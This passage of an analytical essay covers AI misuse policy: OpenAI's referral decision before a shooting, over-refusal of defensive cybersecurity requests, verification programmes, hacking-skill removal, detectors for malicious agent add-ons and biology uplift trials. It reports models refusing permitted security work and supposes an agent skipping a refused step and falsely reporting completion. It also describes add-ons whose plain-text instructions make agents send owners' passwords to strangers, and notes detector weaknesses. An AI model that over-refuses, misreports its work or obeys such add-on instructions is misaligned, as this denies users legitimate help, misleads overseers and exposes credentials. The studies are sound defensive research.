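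The province alleges that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to plan the attack and that a warning could have prevented it. To prevent the attack after a warning in June 2025, the police would have had to identify her, take the report seriously, find grounds to act, and do something whose effect lasted until February. If each step had a 70% chance of success, all four would succeed about 24% of the time. The South Korean police followed up a much more explicit threat and closed the matter the same day. Officers in Tumbler Ridge might have done the same if she had told them she was writing fiction.

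In June 2025, OpenAI did not know which of its banned users would become a killer. If it had known, a 24% chance of saving eight people would easily have justified a phone call. But if one in every 1,000 users with similar conversations went on to commit such an attack, the police would have to follow up more than 4,000 referrals to prevent one attack. Whether OpenAI's decision was unreasonable therefore depends on how much her messages stood out from those of other users it banned for violence. The allegation about the safety team is important because, if staff who read such conversations every day singled hers out, the risk was probably much higher than one in 1,000, and the company had a reason to act that its written threshold did not capture.

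OpenAI defends itself mainly on privacy grounds. In the letter, O'Leary calls referrals "complex, challenging decisions" and stresses the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. Privacy also matters for safety, since users who fear monitoring may hide their problems. But privacy is a stronger reason not to read more conversations than not to refer one that staff had already read and found serious enough to justify a ban.

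### Should the law require referrals?

American law currently leaves most of these judgments to the companies. According to Huxiu, the Stored Communications Act lets a platform voluntarily disclose a user's data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standards for doing so. The article compares the companies' position to *Tarasoff*, a California case on when a therapist must break a patient's confidence to protect someone the patient has threatened. The comparison is limited because a therapist has met the patient, often many times, and can ask whether there is a gun at home, while a company reviewer may be reading one side of a stranger's conversation.

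Huxiu also notes that OpenAI reports threats against others to the police, but not self-harm. The distinction protects people in distress from an armed response, but it can be hard to apply when someone poses both dangers. The Florida analyst wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend and then himself, and Van Rootselaar's attack ended in suicide. In such cases a police visit may be necessary, but threat assessors have warned that contact with investigators can make a suicidal person act sooner.

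After the shooting, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI for changes, and the company promised direct contacts with the country's police. The government has also proposed new online safety rules. AP's *Canada proposes ban on social media accounts for kids under 16* (2026) describes a measure that would bar younger users from social media unless platforms prove they are safe, which differs from requiring chatbot companies to report threats. The court order British Columbia has requested would be closer to a reporting duty, but it would bind only OpenAI.

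A broad duty to report would probably produce too many referrals, because companies would risk punishment for missing a case but face little penalty for reporting a needless one, as banks do with suspicious activity reports. American companies must already report child sexual abuse material they find, but that material is itself illegal, while a duty to report future violence would require companies to predict what a person will do.

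A narrower law could let the company decide whether to report a user to the police but require it to record its reasons, including any staff recommendation that managers overruled. The law could also require the company to let an independent auditor read a sample of the cases it reported and those it did not. For the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025, such a record would have shown who wanted to call the police and why the company did not.

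## How can a security screen tell defence from attack?

Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to threaten a sheriff's office, but many people have one to ask how to break into a computer. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems before criminals do. Analysts take malicious programs apart to learn how to remove them, and engineers often have to exploit a reported flaw to find out whether it is real.

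### Shared words, tools and code

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how a "persistence mechanism" works. This mechanism lets a malicious program survive a restart. Both a defender trying to remove such a program and an attacker trying to build one need to understand it.

The tools overlap just as much. A program that lists the open entry points on a network gives the owner and an intruder the same list, and code that proves a flaw exists usually does so by exploiting it. The main difference between the two sides is whether the system's owner has given permission, which cannot be determined from the question or the code. OpenAI's guide to its programme for security professionals lists malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorised attack testing.

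A filter can therefore stop ordinary work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026), a security researcher describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes. The tool blocked the request and pointed to an application form for verified users.

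### Refusals at a student competition

Campbell and colleagues studied how three AI models from 2024 responded to 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
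| None of eleven security words, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| At least one of the words | 30.5% |
| No claim of authority | 11.6% |
| A claim of authority, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| A security word and a claim of authority | 50.0% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as frequent when a request contained one of the words. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real requests by keyword rather than writing matched pairs. A student who types "exploit" may also be asking for something more dangerous than one who doesn't.

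The words also account for only a small share of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 120 requests contained one of them and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refused requests contained none of the eleven words. Campbell and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to predict refusals. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Security words and claims of authority scored only 0.572, while a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to the whole subject of a request, which is harder for a defender to avoid than a single word.

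The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to an incident and none about reading logs. These differences are somewhat uncertain because a program counted the refusals by searching for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of malware could easily contain either phrase, and an answer about logs is less likely to.

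To check the program, three of the researchers read 200 replies. The program had counted 50% as refusals, and the readers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but that depends on how they chose the 200. Their agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 replies the program counted as refusals were not refusals, while 5 of the other 100 were. In the full collection, the program counted only about 12% of replies as refusals. If the same error rates held there, the two kinds of mistake would roughly cancel out, and the true rate would be about the same.

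The study contains no requests from attackers, so it can't show how well the models told defenders from attackers. It also counts every refusal as a mistake. This is mostly fair, but one student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and a cautious model might reasonably have asked a question first.

### What a claim of authority is worth

Most surprisingly, students who said they had permission were refused more often. The 50% refusal rate for requests that also contained a security word seems to rest on only about ten requests, so it is very weak evidence. The rise from 11.6% to 21.8% is more convincing because it rests on roughly 140 requests.

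When Campbell and colleagues used a model to remove the claims of authority from these requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They appear to have rewritten only requests that a model had already refused. If so, the rate could not have risen, and asking again might have produced some of the fall. In their published example, the rewrite also changed other wording and still mentioned a cybersecurity challenge.

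They suggest that a justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers. That lesson would be sensible up to a point. Anyone can type "I'm authorised", so the claim is evidence of honesty only if defenders make it more often than attackers do. Only about 6% of the students' requests included such a claim. If 18% of attackers' requests did, a claim would triple the odds that the sender was an attacker.

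A claim of authority triples the odds that a sender is an attacker, but those odds stay low when attackers are rare. If one sender in 100 is an attacker, the claim raises the chance to about 3%, so a model that refused everyone who made it would turn away 97 defenders for every three attackers.

A model can reasonably use an unverifiable claim to understand what a person needs, but not to justify giving help that would be dangerous if the claim were false. Nor should the claim make the model refuse something it would otherwise have answered. Admissions of bad intent deserve more weight because people have less reason to invent them, though some do, such as the South Korean man who threatened Anthropic as a joke.

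The problem may be worse for automated agents. A student can rephrase a refused question, but an agent cleaning up after a break-in may skip the refused step and report that it has finished. The agent's instructions will also often include a statement that it has permission, and in this study requests with such statements were refused more often.

### Checking the person instead of the prompt

OpenAI and Anthropic now let security professionals prove who they are outside the conversation. OpenAI began with automated identity checks in February 2026 and then added more levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Its programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, while Anthropic's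 *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three.

| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security and intended use | Fewer refusals of defensive work, but not on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised security models for authorised attack testing |
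| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security and a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence of the team's work and skill, and tighter security | Penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | In-depth review with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people |

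Anthropic prefers evidence its staff can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a document from a recent job. Even after approval, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent at all three levels.

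Identity is weak evidence of intent, since a dishonest employee can have a valid passport too. Checking it mainly makes misuse riskier, because the company knows whom to report and a banned user has more difficulty returning under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with a second ChatGPT account. Anthropic also requires people in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

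The checks for Red Team Access show more about skill than about intent. A tester who holds a certificate and is credited with a published flaw could do more harm than most applicants. Giving such people more help is still reasonable, because they have the most use for it and could lose their careers by misusing it. Anthropic also asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That addresses permission, but it is a promise about future conduct. An approved tester who strays onto another company's network may type much the same requests as before.

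### What verification costs independent researchers

Individuals can apply only for the lowest level at either company. A researcher working alone can therefore get help confirming a flaw but not, officially, developing an exploit for it. OpenAI's limits are tighter, because its lowest level, Daybreak Blue, does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol or several other recent models, while Anthropic's lowest level covers its most capable models. A lone tester also needs separate approval from Anthropic to work on clients' systems.

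Anthropic's programme is free, according to its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, but both companies require a paid plan. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Researchers who have found an unpublished flaw must normally let Anthropic keep their conversations about it. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days.

OpenAI requires a physical security key, a small device that users need to sign in. The key protects approved accounts from thieves, but OpenAI warns that people who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may never get back into their accounts. Its support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed, and the programme is unavailable in some regions. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from some people who had done nothing wrong.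 It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to approve them again.

Both companies acknowledge that approved users still meet some refusals. Many honest people will decide that verification isn't worth the trouble, so the companies should not treat its absence as a warning sign. Suppose that half of defenders and 1% of attackers would complete verification. Completing it would then cut the odds that someone is an attacker by a factor of 50, while not completing it would only about double them.

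### Removing the ability from the model

None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it privately and modify it, and the developer can't check who is using it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit what the model can do for anybody. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general programming skills. Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. These are the results that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot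 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro isolates the effect of the cuts. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But training had raised the score by 57 points since K3, and the cuts removed fewer than ten of them. Hacking a program depends heavily on understanding how it works, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep that understanding.

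Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open release should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But the cuts probably do little to hinder attackers, who can download DeepSeek's model instead. Someone with the weights could also retrain K3.1 Pro on the missing material. The cuts also make the model less useful to defenders, including the organisations that Moonshot hopes will use open models to inspect their own software.

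The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar policy. Beam's developers exclude attack code and malware from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. They tested the model on 50 challenges that required breaking into prepared systems and found its ability "competent but clearly bounded". Filtering training data makes most sense as an addition to other safeguards. For open models, it is one of the few measures a developer can take before releasing the files and losing control of them.

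### Reading software without running it

Developers can test what a model can do by giving it tasks, and security teams can test other software the same way. This is a large advantage over screening people, because an interview can't deter a program and testers don't have to wait for it to attack a real victim.

Two studies from November 2026 tested detectors for malicious add-ons to AI agents. An add-on, which its makers call a skill, is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with some code. Public hubs offer add-ons for download, and one lists more than four million files. A malicious add-on can work without any code, for example through a plain English instruction to send the agent owner's passwords to a stranger.

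*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless add-ons. The detectors read an add-on without running it. Some compare the text with fixed rules, while others have a language model judge it.

| Detector | Malicious add-ons missed | Harmless add-ons flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod, rules only | 92.6% | 0% |
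| skillscan-security, rules only | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with the model Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

Language models clearly helped, but skill-vetter's results depended heavily on the choice of model. Real hubs are also a harder setting, because malicious add-ons are rare there. An earlier survey of 98,380 public add-ons found 157 malicious ones, of which Yang and colleagues could confirm only 95. If one add-on in 1,000 is malicious, fewer than 2% of the add-ons flagged by skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would be malicious. Another of the six detectors advised against installing 45.8% of the add-ons it examined on the hub ClawHub.

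Access to passwords, settings or similar data caused 36% of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues examined, more than any other cause. For example, a detector blocked clawcall, an add-on that makes phone calls for its user, because it sent an access key to an outside service, but that service had issued the key. Sending a key to a stranger looks much the same, so a detector has to check who receives it.

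Many of the misses were also errors of judgement. Skill-vetter passed a malicious add-on 177 times, and in 151 of those cases it had identified the malicious part. In 92 of the 151, it dismissed the danger because the folder contained no code to carry out the instructions, even though an agent or its user could follow them.

Yang and colleagues also separated intent from harm when they checked the labels. They called an add-on "malicious" if its author meant to compromise the user, "risky" if its purpose was legitimate but its behaviour could cause damage, and "suspicious" if they couldn't tell. They left risky and suspicious add-ons out of the test. That was fair to the detectors, which don't make these distinctions, but the error rates therefore cover only the clearer cases. Verdicts could also change between scans of the same add-on. Over three runs on the hardest set, AI-Infra-Guard gave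 inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% of the add-ons.

### Watching it run

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, added a test run. They put each add-on in a sandbox, an isolated environment without real passwords, and had Claude Opus 4.8 use it for up to five minutes with harmless made-up inputs. Other programs recorded the commands, network connections and file changes. They told the agent to skip anything unsafe and record what it skipped, so part of the evidence is a record of actions in the add-on's instructions that the agent did not carry out.

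Fixed rules turn these observations into a score. Each warning sign starts at 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on how serious it is, and the system reduces the points if the evidence is weak. It then calculates:

Run score = strongest sign + 0.1 × (sum of the other signs) + bonus for independent evidence

The maximum score is 100, and a score of 35 or more counts as malicious. Some weak signs can score no more than 25 each, and two of them together would score 27.5, below the threshold. The score is not a probability, and Truong-Le and colleagues did not test how different weights would change the results.

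Finally, a group of language models weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. To find out how much the run contributed, Truong-Le and colleagues gave this group different evidence about the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless add-ons:

| Evidence | Malicious add-ons missed (of 80) | Harmless add-ons flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The add-on's contents | 26 | 21 |
| Contents and matches with fixed rules | 52 | 3 |
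| Contents and test run | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

Running the software reduced both kinds of error, which changing a threshold cannot normally do. A commercial-style comparison with skill-scanner exaggerates this benefit, because the full system used a much larger language model for its final decisions. Aided by a small model, skill-scanner also missed 12 malicious add-ons but flagged 40 harmless ones. In the study by Yang and colleagues, it did far better with a stronger model and different examples.

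Even with the test run, only about 1% of the full system's flags would be right if one add-on in 1,000 were malicious.

### A harmless add-on that scored 92

One of the five false positives was an add-on called research-lookup. Its instructions included a command that installs a supplier's program by downloading a script and running it immediately. Its code read an access key and sent it to an outside service. Criminals use both techniques, but so do many honest developers. Here the command was part of the supplier's documented set-up, and the add-on needed the key to work.

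The test run scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35. The final report stated that the run had found no evidence of malware (confidence 100) and that the installation command was harmless (confidence 100). It also described the same command as dangerous remote code (confidence 92) and the use of the key as data theft (confidence 90), although a further note listed the suspected theft as unconfirmed. The final verdict was "malicious", with a score of 92.

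The models had therefore collected the facts they needed but failed to reconcile them. The final score equals the confidence of the most alarming finding about the installation command, so that finding may have overridden the others, although one example can't establish this. The system was right not to treat the low score of 27.5 as proof of safety, since a short run can miss things. But the score was still some evidence of safety, and two facts with ordinary explanations were not enough to outweigh it.

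A better procedure would make the system settle contradictions before it gives a verdict. For research-lookup, it would have to find out who publishes the installation script and whether the key goes to the service it belongs to. If it still couldn't decide, it could pass the case to a person, which the system can already do but didn't do for any of the 140 test cases.

Yang and colleagues have some evidence that better instructions help. They rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the errors they had found, then tested them on new examples. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter went from flagging an average of 66 add-ons in one set of 150 harmless ones to flagging 9, and it also missed fewer malicious add-ons. But with Qwen3.6, it missed slightly more malicious add-ons in an unfamiliar collection.

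### What a test run can miss

A run shows what a program did once, under particular conditions. Some harmful behaviour appears only with a certain input, a real account, an outside service or more than five minutes of running time. The sandbox agent also chooses which features to try, and another run might go differently. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each add-on once and tested none designed to defeat this system, so the miss rate, 12 out of 80 in their test, could be higher against a determined attacker.

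More runs with more varied inputs would help, but they would take more time and computing. Hubs could save the longest tests for add-ons that ask for passwords or wide access to files, because those could do the most damage if the verdict were wrong.

Users can also limit what an add-on can access after they install it. An add-on that can't read passwords or contact outside computers can't send the passwords to anyone, whatever its author intended. These limits would also stop clawcall from working, because it needs its key and a connection to make a phone call, so someone still has to decide which add-ons deserve an exception.

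## How can we measure whether AI help makes harm more achievable?

A test run can show what an add-on does, but nobody can put a would-be attacker in a sandbox. Researchers can instead give volunteers a safe task that calls for similar skills, let some of them use AI and compare the results. They call the difference uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had:

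Uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Many studies report a ratio instead:

Relative uplift = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

Relative uplift (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) and absolute uplift (the difference between the two rates) can give very different impressions. If AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, it quadruples the rate, but only three more people in a thousand succeed. An increase from 40% to 80% only doubles the rate but adds 400 successes per thousand people.

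Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what people could do without it. It depends on how many people try as well as on how many succeed:

Extra successes = (attempts with AI × success rate with AI) − (attempts without AI × success rate without AI)

A trial measures only the two success rates, not how many people would attempt the real thing. AI could change that number too, for example by making a hopeless project look easy.

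The result also depends on what "without AI" means. If the comparison group has only a search engine, the trial measures what AI in general adds. A company that wants to know what its new model adds should let the comparison group use older and open-weight models, since attackers can already get those. Moonshot used similar reasoning when it tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from extending the frontier of hacking ability.

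### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial of whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to an AI group and 76 to a comparison group.

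The comparison group could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial tested what the models could contribute, not how well the classifiers worked. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before the assignment.

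Asking volunteers to make something dangerous would be unethical, so the researchers set five stand-in tasks. Participants had to measure liquids precisely, keep human cells alive, join pieces of DNA, make a harmless virus that laboratories commonly use, and measure genetic material. The written instructions gave the aim of each task but no method. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

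Scoring relied largely on numerical measurements, such as the share of cells still alive. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the staff who measured the samples did not know which participants had used AI. The researchers had also registered in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three middle tasks, so they could not choose whichever result looked most interesting afterwards.

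| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three main tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. "No significant difference" here means that the result was inconclusive, not that AI was shown to make no difference.

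The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other measures suggest some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell task about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a relative uplift of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this pooled analysis only after low completion rates weakened their original one, so it deserves less weight. Still, a modest benefit is the most likely explanation of these results, and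 a threefold improvement on a typical task looks unlikely for those models and users.

AI users and the comparison group both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see the chatbots as less helpful, while the comparison group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them. People who used the chatbots more did no better on the cell task. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users placed their first orders sooner, but their orders were no more likely to be correct.

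The trial measured skill, which is only one part of capacity. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain. An attacker would also have to combine the separate tasks into one project, which participants did not have to do. One of the two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies and had a seat on the advisory board. The researchers say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

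### Trials of written plans

Earlier trials mostly asked for written answers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on the stages of making a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with access to GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study in which small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Experts found no significant difference in viability between plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone.

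Anthropic got a different result in 2025. In a trial it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model a stricter safety rating. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

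The ratio in Anthropic's trial also depends on how harshly the examiners marked. With the comparison group at 25%, the ratio would have been only 4 even if every AI user had earned a perfect score. If stricter marking had halved both groups' scores, the ratio would have stayed at 2.5, but the difference would have fallen from 38 percentage points to 19.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported a large effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as non-experts with only the internet. This does not contradict the Boston trial, which tested hands-on work rather than written protocols.

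### Tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight collections of biology tasks. Ten had no scientific background and answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most did one programming or design task each, either with AI or without. The AI users could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

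| Average score | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The AI users did better on seven of the eight collections. The exception was the long design task, for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed most of the work of finding information, where AI users would otherwise have had an advantage. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

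Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's summary describes AI users as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure comes with an odds-ratio interval and matches the ratio of the odds, not of the success rates, though the effect is large by either measure.

AI users also outscored experts without AI on three of the four collections that had expert results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A better test would give both groups the same time and include experts with AI, since some attackers may have scientific training.

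On many of the tasks, a model working alone beat novices using models. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices got less out of the models than they could have. On questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard general test, the novices beat every model, but a few participants had found some of those questions online, so the researchers stopped that part of the study early.

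Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study counted participants who never mentioned the safeguards as having no trouble with them, and many of the questions could have come from an ordinary biologist. The result does show that commercial safeguards did not prevent a large uplift on these tasks.

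They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter an attacker more than an open refusal, which only prompts a determined person to look elsewhere. But a chatbot that cannot distinguish attackers from researchers would mislead both, and a false answer about a dangerous organism could hurt somebody.

### Why the results differ

Written plans, computer tasks and laboratory work test different parts of a project. A model can write a plan almost unaided, and an examiner may miss an error that would ruin the experiment. Errors in computer tasks are easier to catch because the answers are definite, but the model can still do most of the work. In a laboratory, the user has to recognise unhealthy cells, keep samples clean and work out why something failed, and a beginner may not know what to ask.

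The length of a trial also affects how much AI appears to help. AI can save a person days of searching, which is a big advantage in a two-day trial but a smaller one over eight weeks, because the comparison group has time to catch up. An attacker with no deadline might therefore gain less than a short trial suggests, though speed could still help someone who fears discovery.

A real uplift in planning may be hard to detect in a laboratory trial. Suppose a project needs both a sound plan and good practical skills. AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%, but the chance of carrying it out is 5% either way. The chance of completing the project then rises from 1% to 4%, which is also a fourfold increase. But in a trial with 77 people in each group, we would expect only about one success without AI and three with it, and the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

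Step-by-step records are therefore useful because they can show which obstacle AI removed and which remained, even if nobody completes the whole task. Hong and colleagues' finding that AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 steps is more informative than the count of four successes against five. However, the steps are not independent, because a person has to complete one before starting the next.

AI can also affect people's confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI users were more confident than the comparison group at every stage, and both groups overestimated their accuracy. When AI users said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. Misplaced confidence could encourage more people to begin a harmful project, but it could also cause more of them to fail. No trial has measured which effect is larger.

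### How quickly the results go out of date

All of these trials used models that companies have since replaced. The two studies from January 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. The Boston participants used models from the first half of 2025 for most of the trial and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are much more capable.

A finding of uplift is more likely to hold for later models than a finding of no uplift. If Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans, a stronger model would probably help at least as much unless its safeguards prevented it. But the failure of models from mid-2025 to help people finish a laboratory task is weak evidence that models from late 2026 would also fail to help.

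Some parts of the Boston result are more likely to have changed than others. The models made errors with DNA sequences because they lacked knowledge and reasoned poorly, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific tools that make fewer of these errors. Users' poor manual skills are harder for a chatbot to fix, although a model that watches live video and corrects the user might help. Users are also getting better at working with AI. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

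Repeating an eight-week trial for every new model would be impractical. Developers could first give the computer tasks to the model alone, then start a new laboratory trial when its scores rise sharply. They could also reuse a comparison group's results, since searching the web without AI changes fairly slowly. Comparing a new group with an old one would lose the benefit of random assignment, but it would be better than relying on a trial of models no longer in use.

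### Judging what an answer would enable

Uplift trials take place before a model's release or long afterwards, but a chatbot has to reply within seconds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, published in August 2025, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI described a training method that applies the idea of uplift to each reply. They trained models to base replies on how dangerous the content would be, rather than on the user's presumed intent.

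OpenAI's o3 model was given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased as an engineering problem but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". The model had been trained to classify requests, and a small change in wording changed the classification, even though the dangerous details would have been the same in either reply.

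Safe-completion training begins with examples of three kinds of reply. The model answers a harmless question in full, gives only general information where details could be dangerous, and refuses if it cannot safely help at all, suggesting an alternative where possible. It then practises on many requests and earns a reward for each reply:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it offers a useful, safe alternative. Here is how some replies to the fireworks question might score, with invented numbers:

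| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General principles and where to find professional standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A fuller explanation with one slightly risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

As in Singer's threat formula, the product is zero if either factor is zero, so a clearly dangerous answer earns no reward. But in the invented example, the slightly risky reply earns the highest reward because its extra helpfulness outweighs a small loss of safety. Developers therefore have to score safety strictly on the most serious subjects.

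OpenAI also changed its rule on crime. The old rule depended on whether a request sought, or closely resembled a request for, instructions for wrongdoing. The new rule depends on whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For instance, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not coach someone through a theft. Applying the new rule requires a judgement about marginal risk, since widely known information lowers the barrier very little.

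### Tests of safe completions

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with the new method. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each, and another model graded the replies.

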